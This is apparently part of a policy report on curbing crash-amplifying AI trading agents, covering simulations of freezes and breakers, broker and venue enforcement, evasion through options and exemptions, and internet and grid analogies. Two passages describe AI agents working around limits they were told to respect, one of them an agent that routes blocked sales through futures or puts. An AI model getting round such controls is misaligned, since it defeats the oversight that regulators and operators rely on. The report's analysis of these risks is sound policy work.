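The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading. When the researchers instead had agents sell at the same 3 percent threshold, as a stop-loss does, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The runs covered all three models and all three shocks.

The first stop-loss sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. Luna's agents otherwise ignored price changes, but now they amplified the fall, because the stop-loss sells regardless of what the language model would have decided.

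The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. In the outside crash, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze in place. A direction-restricted rule that exempted protective sales would have the same gap, and these results are the strongest evidence against such an exemption.

The uniform threshold probably made the cascade worse. In Mizuta and Yagi's simulation of mistaken orders, traders begin stop-loss selling at different prices, each set below the trader's own estimate of the share's true value by 10 to 30 percent of the true value. Their selling then fades as they reassess the share. Without an effective safeguard, prices there fell by about 20 percent, compared with more than half in the market with the uniform threshold. The two markets differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap comes from the thresholds.

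### Why the exchange pause did not start

The researchers also added a version of LULD to the market, with a band of 5 percent around the five-minute average price.

After the false news, LULD did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price and the band moved down too. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still dropped 8.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent without LULD.

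In the outside crash, LULD did pause trading, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 percent, still well above the 9.2 percent without agents. LULD therefore helped against the faster shock but was poorly suited to agents whose decisions are spread over minutes.

The order freeze avoided this problem because it reacts to a small fall within a single minute, before an average can move far.

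### False halts in calm hours

Such a sensitive trigger also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. If the halts do not overlap, the Gemini agents cannot trade for about 24 minutes of that hour.

Gemini's agents triggered more halts because they buy after small falls, and their purchases move the price. The freeze therefore placed the heaviest burden on the population that did the most to dampen falls. Raising the trigger from three to five standard deviations reduced halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With this higher trigger, the freeze and loss limits together still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

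With both safeguards, Gemini's agents traded 4.1 percent of their holdings in a calm hour instead of 9.8 percent. Most of this reduction seems to come from the 300-share cap, which equals the agents' starting holding and so prevents them from buying more. Trading returned to 9.8 percent when the researchers raised the cap to 600.

Under the lower cap, an agent that starts with 300 shares in a falling market may sell but not buy until its losses halt it completely, which is the opposite of a direction-restricted rule.

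### Clocks, speed and order size

Real agents do not all take four minutes to decide. When the researchers gave each DeepSeek agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false news caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, down from 100 percent. It still did so in 97 percent of runs with 600 agents, so varying the cycles raises the number of agents needed for a crash but does not remove the danger.

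Varied clocks helped less against the outside crash, which 400 agents still deepened to 13.3 percent. The agents keep seeing a falling price and have repeated chances to sell, so spreading out their first decisions is not enough.

Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. When each sale was split into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash after false news, but 400 always did. In the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents, the same split reduced the fall from 17.3 to 11.2 percent.

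The outside crash was much deeper, at 35.9 percent, when DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four, because they sold again before the market had absorbed earlier sales. Even with these faster agents, the freeze and loss limits together kept the fall to 9.2 percent. Agents are likely to get faster, so a safeguard that works at any speed is more valuable than one that relies on today's delays between decisions.

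The number of agents needed also grows with market size. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents had the same effect as 300 in the original, so 400 agents is not a meaningful threshold for shares in large companies.

### Capping how much agents trade

In Kohli's simulation, agents manage savings over years and together hold 5 percent of a market of 20 stocks. The stocks' underlying returns come from real US data for 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents use volatility targets, and 30 percent use drawdown controls. Their combined holdings equal about 12.6 days of market volume at the model's normal rate of trading. If they all tried to sell a tenth of their holdings on the same day, their orders would exceed the market's normal daily volume.

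Kohli measures the harm by how far the agents themselves push down the share index over five days. The measure, called tail liquidation, is the fall that only 1 percent of periods exceed. Without safeguards, the fall was 1.4 to 2 percent, depending on the set of runs.

The main restriction is a participation breaker. It takes effect when the agents' combined net trading exceeds a set fraction of the day's volume, and caps that trading at half that fraction. Kohli compared the breaker with other measures in pairs of simulations with the same clients, views and underlying returns.

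| Measure | Change in tail liquidation | Days on which the breaker limited trading |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker: starts at 10% of volume, caps at 5% | −59% | 54.4% |
| Breaker: starts at 20%, caps at 10% | −35% | 14.6% |
| Breaker: starts at 30%, caps at 15% | −27% | 10.2% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | No breaker |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | No breaker |
| Trades spread over five days, varied risk rules and the 20% breaker | −63% | 0.7% |
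| Ten equal model providers | No clear change | No breaker |

The tightest breaker cut tail liquidation by 59 percent, but it limited trading on more than half of all days, so it worked more like a permanent limit than an emergency measure. This is probably partly because agents whose sales are blocked try again the next day if they still have reason to sell, which can keep the breaker in force.

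Varying the risk rules addresses the problem earlier. Agents receive different volatility targets, loss thresholds and periods for measuring volatility, so fewer of them try to sell on the same day. This alone cut tail liquidation by 52 percent. Adding slower trading and the middle breaker increased the reduction to 63 percent, and the breaker was needed on only 0.7 percent of days.

Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing simultaneous selling, and the breaker was a rarely used backstop. A direction-restricted rule also seems better used as a backstop, because every restriction has drawbacks when it binds, and mistakes matter less if it rarely binds.

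The best preventive measure depends on what makes the agents sell. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19 percent. When the agents used drawdown controls, varying the rules cut it by 8 percent and spreading trades cut it by 34 percent. Volatility targets respond to market-wide volatility, which slower trading barely changes. Drawdown controls cause large sudden sales, which do less damage when agents spread them out.

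The combined measure cut tail liquidation by 59 to 70 percent under all 14 changes to the model's assumptions, without a measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed the market fall of 2020 with agents holding 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points without safeguards and 2.5 with the combined measure, though the second estimate is imprecise.

### When diversity helps

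Having ten equal providers did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation, because their clients still used the same kinds of risk rules. Provider diversity did help when a fault affected only one provider's model, because the damage was much smaller if that provider had fewer clients.

In the one-hour market, by contrast, mixing the three language models reduced the fall in the outside crash from 17.3 percent with DeepSeek alone to 12.8 percent. The results are compatible because these models react differently to a falling price. A third of the mixed population ran on Luna, which does not sell in response to price.

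The diversity that matters is therefore in how agents react to price, and more variety does not always help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gave agents five investor personalities, including a trend follower. The personalities reduced the damage from DeepSeek's agents, but 400 Luna agents, which had been harmless in the outside crash, now deepened it from 9.2 to 12.7 percent.

### What neither experiment tested

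The order freeze blocks both buying and selling, as does a loss limit once it halts an agent. Kohli's breaker caps both net buying and net selling. None of these tests shows what happens when agents must stop selling when prices are falling but may still buy.

Kohli's model contains one direction-restricted rule. Once the index has fallen 7 percent in a day, the agents' trading cannot push it down further that day. This rule applied in every simulation, with and without the other safeguards, so there is no simulation without it to compare against. It also takes effect very rarely.

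Blocking buyers may do some harm. When Kohli replayed the 2008 crisis with agents holding 10 percent of the market, the agents sold early and bought again before the bottom, which made the lowest point about 1.5 percentage points shallower. With the combined safeguards, the benefit shrank to 1.1 points, as one would expect if the safeguards held back some purchases. However, the margins of error overlap, and slower trading could explain the difference just as well as the breaker could.

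The older simulations of short-selling rules by Mizuta, Izumi and colleagues and by Dercole and Radi do not fill this gap, because their traders do not interpret news or choose between buying and selling the way a language model does.

### The missing experiment

Most of the parts for a direct test already exist. The test would use the one-hour market to compare an order freeze, a block on sales alone, and a cap on sales. All three should start at the same trigger and last the same amount of time. Mizuta and Yagi provide a good template because they tested a price limit and a circuit breaker with the same settings and random numbers, and ran each of 35 combinations 100 times.

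The table shows what to expect for 400 Gemini agents in the outside crash. The first two results come from the existing experiment, and the others are rough calculations.

| Restriction on agents | Sales | Purchases | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | 10.8% |
| Freeze | Blocked | Blocked | 9.2% |
| Block on sales | Blocked | Allowed | 7.7% to 9.2% |
| Cap on sales of 40 shares a second | Limited | Allowed | Up to 0.5 points deeper than with the block |

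A freeze can at best remove the agents' effect, but a block on sales could make the crash milder than it would have been without agents, because the agents could still buy. With 400 agents each deciding every four minutes, about 1.7 decide each second. If 67 percent of them chose to buy, and each bought 109 shares, Gemini's average purchase, they would buy about 122 shares a second, enough to reduce the fall by 1.5 percentage points.

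The true benefit would almost certainly be smaller, because Gemini bought that often only when it had just acquired its shares, and a crash soon puts such agents at a loss. Raising the cap on holdings from 300 to 600 shares let agents buy more, but it changed the falls under loss limits by at most 0.1 points. This is discouraging, though those limits also stopped agents at a 3 percent loss, before the deepest part of the crash.

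The cap on sales is worth including because it might prevent a rush to sell before the restriction starts. At 40 shares a second, the agents' selling would deepen a price fall by about 50 cents, and 400 agents could sell all their shares in 50 minutes.

The share of dip-buyers in the population should range from zero to 100 percent, because Luna's agents would behave identically under a freeze and a block. The test would also need far more precise measurements of how often models buy. A frequency of 67 percent means six of nine answers, which is consistent with a true rate of about 35 to 88 percent. With 200 answers, the margin of error would shrink to about 6 or 7 points either way.

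Several of the existing test's conditions favour the restrictions and should change:

- Some declines should last longer than the restriction, so that agents still want to sell when it ends.
- In some runs, agents should learn true bad news before the value traders do, to measure how long a block on sales delays a justified fall.
- Good news, both true and false, should test the opposite restriction, which blocks purchases, and show whether prices settle too high.
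- Some agents should receive the rule's threshold and duration in their instructions, because agents that follow fixed probabilities cannot rush to sell before a restriction or avoid buying shares that they may be unable to resell.

The last change requires live language models instead of tables of probabilities. This is feasible on a small scale because the live test with Luna needed only about 10,000 calls for 15 runs.

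Finally, the market needs an order book, a record of the bids and offers waiting at each price. The one-hour market calculates prices directly from net sales, so it can't show whether buyers find sellers or whether waiting orders disappear. The thinner trading that Oriol and Veryzhenko found under a short-sale restriction could offset the benefit of a milder crash here.

If a block on sales did no better than a freeze with a realistic number of dip-buyers, the freeze would be the better choice for short emergencies, because it needs no reference level or test of direction. The block's extra complexity would be justified only if it led to smaller falls, faster recoveries or less harmful false alarms. Less harmful false alarms may be the easiest of these to achieve, since agents could still buy when the trigger went off by mistake.

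## Enforcement and evasion

In the simulations, an order freeze applied to every agent as soon as it took effect. In a real market, somebody has to apply the rule to each order, and agents or their owners may find other ways to make the trades it blocks. Weak enforcement and evasion both lower the rule's coverage.

### Where to apply the rule

An agent's order passes from a language model to the platform that runs the agent, then to a broker, and finally to a trading venue. A rule could apply at any of these four points.

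| Point | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The agent's plan and the data it has received | The model may misread or ignore the rule |
| Agent platform | All orders from the platform's own agents | Clients can switch platforms or place orders themselves |
| Broker | Each customer's orders and positions at that firm | Customers can use several brokers, and orders from agents may look like any others |
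| Trading venue | Current prices and every order sent to the venue | The venue depends on brokers to say who is behind an order |

Putting the rule in the model's instructions takes almost no effort and lets an agent plan for a restriction. But the model then decides whether the rule applies, and AI agents have sometimes worked around limits they were told to respect.

A check by the platform is more reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the harness, the software around a model that turns its output into actions. A program in the harness can test each order before it leaves the platform, whatever the model's reasoning was. But the platform can check only its own agents, and a runaway may involve the agents of many companies. Brokers and trading venues are better placed to apply one rule to all of them, and they already have much of what they would need to do so.

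### What brokers must already check

Until 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, and trusted the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. Traders called this "naked" access. Relying on a model's instructions to enforce a rule would be similar.

Rule 15c3-5, adopted in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), ended the practice by requiring orders to pass automatic checks before they reach a venue. The broker must control those checks itself, with limited exceptions. The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million, so a check made afterwards would come too late.

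The broker has to reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and SEC guidance also calls for a credit or capital limit for each customer and for the broker as a whole. These checks would not stop a runaway price move, because ten thousand small, correctly priced sales from customers with plenty of money would pass all of them, even if together they pushed the price down 10 percent.

However, SEC Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to block orders that violate any other regulation that must be met before an order is entered. A ban on amplifying orders could be one of those regulations. The broker already knows whether an order is a purchase or a sale, so it would need only a signal that the restriction had started and in which direction. The SEC expected Rule 15c3-5 itself to cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $114 million to set up, and expected 95 percent of them to need only upgrades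 to existing systems.

Broker checks also have gaps. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that left some aggressively priced order types out of their price controls. Others used vendors' tools without understanding them, or relied on a trading venue alone to set their limits. A direction test would need to cover every order type, because an agent that tries different types to complete a trade could soon find one the test missed.

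### The European kill function

EU firms that trade by algorithm have similar duties under RTS 6, the technical standard in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of instruments and venues it uses. It must also test that the algorithm works under stress and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Annual stress tests use twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, but each firm tests its own systems separately.

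RTS 6 also requires a kill function. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on any or all venues. Cancelling every order in a crash would remove buy orders as well as sell orders. The firm could instead make the function directional by cancelling only its agents' sell orders, but it would still need a separate check to block new sell orders.

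A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a venue must also be able to monitor their orders and, in some cases, block or cancel them automatically (European Commission). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own kill function. They use it when a member asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended a trader. A regulator could therefore stop a particular group of agents through the venue, but this would halt those agents completely.

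### How a venue knows which orders to block

A venue can't tell from a sell order's price and size whether the seller owns the shares. US brokers therefore mark every sell order "long", "short" or "short exempt". The SEC's *Regulation SHO* allows brokers to mark an order "long" only if the seller counts as owning the shares.

Rule 201, the current uptick rule, uses these marks. Suppose a share closed at $50 yesterday and falls to $45 today.

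1. The exchange that lists the share confirms the 10 percent fall and notifies the processor that combines price data from all venues.
2. The processor announces the restriction to the whole market.
3. Every venue blocks orders marked short at or below the best bid.
4. Orders marked long or short exempt go through as usual.

To enforce a short-sale restriction, each participant needs only one piece of information. The listing exchange knows the stock's price, the broker knows whether the seller is selling short and marks the order accordingly, and the trading venue checks that mark. The weakness is that a short sale wrongly marked as long will pass.

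*Unshackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) points out that the old tick test became harder to verify as trading grew and spread across many venues. Suppose a share trades at $20.00, then at $20.02 on a second venue, then at $20.01. The last change was a fall, so the next short sale must be at $20.02 or more. But if the second venue takes a minute to report its trade, the record shows a rise from $20.00 to $20.01, and a short sale at $20.01 looks legal.

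The SEC said that even instant reports could arrive out of order. A rule for AI agents should therefore depend on one published signal rather than on a sequence of events that each platform has to reconstruct.

### Which orders come from agents, and who answers for them

A rule that covers agents' ordinary sales needs a new order mark, because "long" and "short" don't identify who made the decision. RTS 6 comes close to providing one by requiring a firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. An agent is harder to identify when it logs in to its owner's ordinary brokerage account, because its orders could look as if the owner had placed them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need work.

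Enforcement also depends on what counts as an agent. RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from testing if it only makes investment decisions and people carry out its orders by non-automated means. That seems reasonable when a person reads the advice and then decides. But if a direction-restricted rule had the same exemption, a platform could add a "confirm" button and argue that its clients were placing the orders. If clients press it within seconds and almost never refuse, the market effect is the same as that of an autonomous agent. A better definition would depend on how often people change or reject what the agent proposes.

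In the US, a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. In the EU, a firm remains fully responsible when it buys trading software, and is also responsible for clients who trade under its code. Neither regime lets a broker avoid its duties by blaming a model's developer, so brokers have a strong reason to find out which customers use agents.

RTS 6 requires a firm to record every material change to its trading software, including who made the change and who approved it. Compliance may be harder for a firm that rents a language model from an outside developer, because the firm may not know when the model has changed. One update could also alter the behaviour of agents at hundreds of firms on the same day.

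### A shared total without shared data

Some rules depend on the total amount that all agents are selling, which no single platform or broker knows. Platforms can't simply pool their clients' trades, because the trades are confidential. Kohli proposes computing the total without revealing the individual figures.

The first part of the method is secure aggregation. Suppose one platform's clients have sold 50 shares and another's have sold 30. The platforms agree on a secret random number, say 700. The first adds it to its count and reports 750, and the second subtracts it from its count and reports −670. Neither report on its own reveals the platform's sales, but the two add up to 80, the true total. With more platforms, each pair can use its own random number.

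The total could still reveal information about a client, for example if everyone else's trades were known. The second part, differential privacy, therefore adds random noise to the total. A lower value of the parameter ε means more noise and stricter privacy. A supervisor compares the noisy total with a threshold and tells all platforms when to apply the restriction.

Kohli tested this with the participation breaker that starts at 20 percent of market volume. With the exact total, the breaker cut tail liquidation by 41 percent in these runs.

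| Clients | Privacy | Change in tail liquidation | Extra days with the breaker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Strict (ε = 0.5) | −24% | 23.4 percentage points |
| 100,000 | Loose (ε = 4) | −39% | 2.6 percentage points |
| 1 million | Strict (ε = 0.5) | −42% | −1.0 percentage points |
| 10 million | Strict (ε = 0.5) | −41% | None |

With 10 million clients, even strict privacy had no downside. With 100,000, the noise raised the share of days on which the breaker tripped by nearly 25 percentage points, and the breaker did less good. The noise has to be large enough to hide any one client's trades. If 100 times as many clients share the same total wealth, each client's trades are about a hundredth of the size, so the noise can be too.

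Measuring similarity between agents is easier than running a breaker because the noise averages out over many days. With 100,000 clients and strict privacy, the typical error in the effective number of independent decision-makers was 0.2 percent.

The method suits a direction-restricted rule because the sign of the total shows whether agents are buying or selling on balance. The main difficulty is dishonesty. Kohli assumes the system works correctly and does not examine wider collusion between platforms and whoever computes the total. A platform could also delay the restriction by reporting too few sales, and the encryption that protects its clients would hide the false figure. Regulators would still need to audit each platform's records.

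### Selling through options

Even if checks on share sales were perfect, traders could still bet on a fall in other ways, such as by using options. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call option is the right to buy one at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $50, and a trader buys a put and sells a call, both with a fixed price of $50. If the share drops to $40, the put is worth $10. If it rises to $60, the trader loses $10 on the call. Apart from the cost of the options, the result is the same as selling the share short at $50.

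*Are shorts restricted when options are an option?* (Brand, Molnar and Tengulov, 2022) measures how much trading moves to options when Rule 201 takes effect. It uses US data from 2011 to 2020 and examines short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back.

| Measure | Change after Rule 201 took effect |
|---|---|
| Short interest, companies without options | −78% |
| Short interest, companies with options | −6.7% |
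| Put options outstanding | +61% |
| Trading in put options | +87% |
| Call options outstanding | +40% |
| Trading in call options | +80% |

Taken literally, the first two rows imply that over 90 percent of the blocked short selling was replaced where options were available. With substitution that high, even a rule covering every agent would stop a runaway only if κ were below about 1.1.

The figures probably overstate the effect. Rule 201 lasts two days at most and does not make anyone close a short position, so it seems unlikely to cut short interest by 78 percent on its own. Barardehi and colleagues, who compared shares just above and below the threshold, found that short selling fell by only 8 percent. Brand and colleagues also report that the gap between bid and ask prices more than doubled, while the threshold studies found that the restriction narrowed it. Much of what Brand and colleagues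 measured may therefore result from a 10 percent price fall, after which some short sellers take their profits and many traders want options. Companies with options also tend to be larger than those without.

Brand and colleagues think hedging by options dealers explains part of the gap between the two groups. A dealer who sells a put loses money if the share falls, and hedges by selling the share short, which would explain why short interest fell so little where options existed.

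Suppose an agent that is not allowed to sell 10,000 shares buys puts on 10,000 shares instead. If the puts gain 50 cents per share for each dollar the price falls, the dealer who sold them shorts 5,000 shares as a hedge. As the price drops, the puts become more sensitive, and once they gain 80 cents per dollar, the dealer has to short another 3,000. The rule has replaced a single sale with a series of sales triggered by falling prices, much like portfolio insurance in 1987. This raises κ, so the substitute can be worse than the original trade in that respect.

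Rule 201 limits the damage because it covers dealers' hedges too. A rule that covered only AI agents would not.

### What the 2008 ban showed

The US banned short sales of financial companies' shares from 19 September to 8 October 2008. *Market Declines* (Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, 2012) reports that options dealers could still sell short to hedge, but only until the end of the first day. By midday that day, several had threatened to stop trading. The SEC extended their exemption before the market opened on Monday.

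Brand and colleagues cite two studies which found that put options did not replace short sales during this ban, because options had become too expensive. Battalio and colleagues estimate the extra cost of trading options on the banned shares at about $505 million over 14 trading days, including more than $110 million on the first day. They attribute the later costs to uncertainty about the rules.

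So substitution depends heavily on price. A regulator could reduce it by restricting dealers' hedges, but everyone who uses options for other reasons would pay more, and dealers might leave the market when investors most need protection. The ban did not stop the shares it covered from falling more than 12 percent while it was in force, but this is weak evidence about its effect because we don't know how they would have done without it.

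If a ban on short selling names individual companies, traders can also get around it by shorting a fund that holds those companies' shares. When the fund's price falls below the value of its holdings, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the shares, so the restricted shares still come under selling pressure. Applying the ban to arbitrageurs' short sales would slow this down, but arbitrageurs who already owned the shares could still sell them.

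When a blocked trade has no good substitute, a restriction on some shares can also reduce selling in others. The SEC abolished the tick test in July 2007, and short selling rose from 37.5 to 43.5 percent of New York trading even in the pilot shares, which had been exempt since 2005. Program trades made up about a third of the increase. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that the test had made it hard to short many shares at once, so traders had avoided the whole strategy.

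### Exemptions, foreign desks and split accounts

Exemptions are the simplest way around a rule because using them is legal. The SEC estimated from Nasdaq data for early 2005 that 28.5 percent of short-sale orders were short exempt. Rule 201 includes exemptions for arbitrage, small odd-sized orders and some sales at the day's average price. One commenter warned the SEC that each exemption encourages other traders to arrange their business to qualify.

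The exemption for average-price sales normally covers only actively traded shares, but a less active share can qualify if it makes up no more than 5 percent of a basket of at least 20 securities. An agent that searches for the cheapest permitted way to sell might start to assemble such baskets. The SEC anticipated something like this and excluded sales meant to affect the price, but a seller's purpose is hard to establish when the seller is a program.

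Traders can also move a trade elsewhere. In the so-called fax market, US brokers agreed trades in New York and then faxed the details to a foreign office, which recorded the trades as its own. A 1994 SEC study estimated that about seven million shares a day in New York-listed companies went abroad this way, many of them nominally to London. Much of this trading probably had nothing to do with short selling.

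The SEC responded by looking at where the parties made the agreement. If a US fund manager and a US broker agree on the price of 500,000 shares, the short-sale rule applies even if a foreign desk executes the order. Index arbitrageurs had a related gap, because they could sell some holdings without obeying the tick test. In 1990 the SEC ended this exemption for holdings acquired offshore, unless the original seller had followed the tick test or a similar foreign rule.

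For AI agents, the place of agreement may be hard to determine, because a model in one country can act for a client in a second and trade in a third. Attaching the rule to the client's account would be simpler, since the rule would then apply wherever the order goes.

Splitting a trade across accounts is less of a problem for a direction-restricted rule than for a cap. Under a cap of 10,000 shares per account, someone with 50 accounts can still trade 500,000 shares, but a ban on selling blocks every sale, however small. Splitting gets around the ban only if the rule exempts small orders or if some of the accounts are not marked as belonging to agents.

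Short-sale rules have a subtler version of this problem. GlobalCapital's *Requirements For Short Sales In Threshold Securities* explains that sellers must generally add up their positions across all accounts, but brokers may treat separate trading units as separate sellers. Suppose one desk at a bank owns 600 shares and another is short 1,000. The bank as a whole is short 400, so under the general rule a sale by the first desk would count as short. If the desks are treated as separate sellers, the first desk can mark its sale long and avoid the restriction.

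To use this exception, a broker needs a written plan for its units. Each unit must calculate its own position before every sale, no trader may belong to two units at once, and the units may not coordinate their strategies. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Turns Attention to Reg SHO Aggregation Unit* reports that SEC enforcement staff are interested in how firms use the exception. AI agents would weaken the ban on coordination in particular. Two desks that run the same model could sell the same shares at the same moment without communicating, so the ban would not make them independent.

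### Whether AI makes evasion easier

An AI agent can undermine a rule without intending to evade it. Suppose an agent has to cut its exposure to shares by 20 percent to meet a client's volatility target, and its sell orders fail. It could still complete the task by selling index futures, buying puts or buying a fund that rises when shares fall. A capable agent will probably try these options in order, starting with the cheapest, as a good human trader would.

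Evasion is a bigger problem when agents adapt quickly and in similar ways. After the tick test ended, short selling in the newly freed shares took almost two weeks to catch up with the pilot shares. Boehmer and colleagues attribute the delay to the time traders needed to adjust their strategies and technology. An agent that can read the new rule might adjust the same day. If thousands of agents run on one model, they may also pick the same substitute, and a restriction on shares could then cause a sudden rush into index futures.

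Software is much easier to supervise than people. A program can inspect every order before it leaves the platform, even for a million agents at once. A human trader can phone another broker or ask a colleague to place the trade, but an agent can act only through the tools its operator has connected. If the operator removes its access to options trading, the agent can't use options to evade the rule at all.

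The check could also test the client's overall exposure instead of individual orders. Before each order, it would calculate how much the client would gain or lose if the share price moved by a dollar, counting shares, futures, options and funds together. While selling was restricted, it would block any order that reduced the client's exposure to a rising price. In the earlier example, buying puts on 10,000 shares would count as selling 5,000 shares, so the check would block it. This test works whatever the agent's purpose, and it would block most of the methods traders used to evade short-sale rules.

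An exposure test has to run where all of a client's positions are visible, so it could run on the platform or at the broker but not at a trading venue. If a client has accounts at two brokers, one of them or the platform would have to combine the records. The test would also block genuine protection, such as puts bought by someone close to retirement, and it would not stop clients from reading their agent's advice and then selling by hand.

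For agents, regulators could also measure substitution in advance. RTS 6 already requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market. A firm could run its agent in a simulated market fall, block its share sales, and record how much of the selling moved to futures, options or funds. It could repeat the same fall many times, which isn't possible with human traders. Testing one agent wouldn't show what happens when many switch to the same substitute, so the regulator would need to run agents from different firms together.

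## Agent populations outside financial markets

Millions of automated devices on the internet and the electricity grid already adjust their behaviour to a shared quantity. Unlike a share price, this quantity has a known reference level. An internet link has a fixed capacity, and the European grid has a target frequency of 50 hertz.

### How internet senders slow down

Data crosses the internet in packets. When more packets arrive at a link than it can carry, they queue, and some are lost. In the mid-1980s, computers often resent packets that were still on their way or had already arrived, which made the queues worse. Floyd (2000) explains in *Congestion Control Principles* that this "congestion collapse" was stable, so a network could stay at a small fraction of its normal traffic.

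The engineer Van Jacobson began developing the remedy in 1986, and it is now part of TCP, a standard set of rules for sending data. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) describes how it works. Each sender limits how many packets it has in transit. While no packets go missing, it raises the limit by about one packet per round trip (additive increase). When it detects a loss, it halves the limit (multiplicative decrease). If acknowledgements stop arriving altogether, it cuts the limit to one packet and builds up again.

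Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip. One sends 80 and the other 20, so the next increase causes losses and both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. After 25 round trips they reach 65 and 35, and the link is full again. They halve once more and climb to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between them shrinks from 60 to 30 to 15, so the rule also makes their shares more equal.

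TCP is stricter than a direction-restricted rule because it requires a dampening action instead of only forbidding amplifying ones. Such a requirement can cause overcorrection, but TCP largely avoids this because each sender cuts its traffic by a fraction of its current rate. If every sender halves its traffic, the total halves regardless of the number of senders.

### Senders that ignore the signal

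A sender can gain by disobeying the rule. If one of the two senders ignores losses and keeps sending 60 packets, the number the other sends moves between 20 and 40.

Floyd reports a simulation of a worse case, in which three TCP senders that obey the rule share a link with a fourth sender that never slows down. The fourth sender's packets must also cross a second link with 9 percent of the shared link's capacity. When the fourth sender used 0.7 percent of the shared link, useful traffic filled 99.2 percent of it. When the fourth sender tried to send more than the whole shared link could carry, useful traffic fell to 10.7 percent, because its packets crowded out the other senders' traffic and most of them were then dropped at the second link.

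Senders can also evade the rule without breaking it. A web browser that opens four connections to one site and loses a packet on one of them halves only that connection, so its total traffic drops by an eighth instead of half. Floyd feared that developers would compete by advertising ever more aggressive software until nobody slowed down at all. An internet standard of the time set a limit of two connections per server for browsers.

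Standards alone can't enforce this. *New CC Algorithms* (2024), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, reports that developers deployed two newer congestion control methods, CUBIC and BBR, without waiting for the IETF's approval. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* argues that routers, the devices that forward packets, should identify and restrict heavy senders that do not slow down. This is equivalent to checking orders at the broker or the exchange instead of relying on each agent's instructions.

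### The 50.2 Hz problem

A grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Döring, an engineer at the consultancy Ecofys, explains that German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made small generators, including solar panels, switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is a dampening action, because it removes some of the surplus. All the panels would switch off together, but this hardly mattered at the time because solar power was negligible.

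According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), by 2011 about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity could have shut down at once in sunny weather, while the European grid's reserves could cover a loss of up to 3 GW. If a surplus of 2 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, losing 9 GW would have turned it into a shortage of 7 GW. Although each installation on its own would have passed a direction test, their combined correction would have been four and a half times as large as the original disturbance, a loop gain of −4.5.

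FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum of grid engineers, estimated that about 315,000 installations needed changes, at a cost of 65 to 175 million euros. The government made the changes compulsory in July 2012. The ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), deals with the inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid:

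1. If possible, the inverter reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises.
2. If that would require a new inverter, the existing one gets its own cut-off between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. Grid operators spread the cut-offs evenly across the affected capacity, and each inverter waits at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.
3. If even that would require a new inverter, the owner does not have to change anything.

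Both methods replace one large step with a graduated response. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) model the first method in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* as a cut of 40 percent of output per hertz above 50.2 Hz. At 50.45 Hz, 9 GW of solar power would therefore fall by 0.9 GW. The second method has 16 possible cut-offs, so if all 9 GW used it, each step would remove only about 0.56 GW. Varying the agents' risk rules worked in a similar way in Kohli's simulation.

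The retrofit was cheap per device but slow. The transmission operators' page *System Stability Regulation* reports that grid operators had converted 193,717 inverters by the end of September 2013, and its cost figures work out to roughly 65 euros per inverter. Most installations needed a visit from a technician, and pv magazine (2014) reported delays because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Installations of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt.

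The programme covered about 500,000 plants and was complete by the end of 2018. Even then, Döring and colleagues estimated that small plants supplying 2.65 to 3.35 GW could still disconnect too early, against a target of at most 3.16 GW. They also thought it unclear how inverters with staggered cut-offs would behave in a real disturbance, because nobody had specified how quickly each one had to react.

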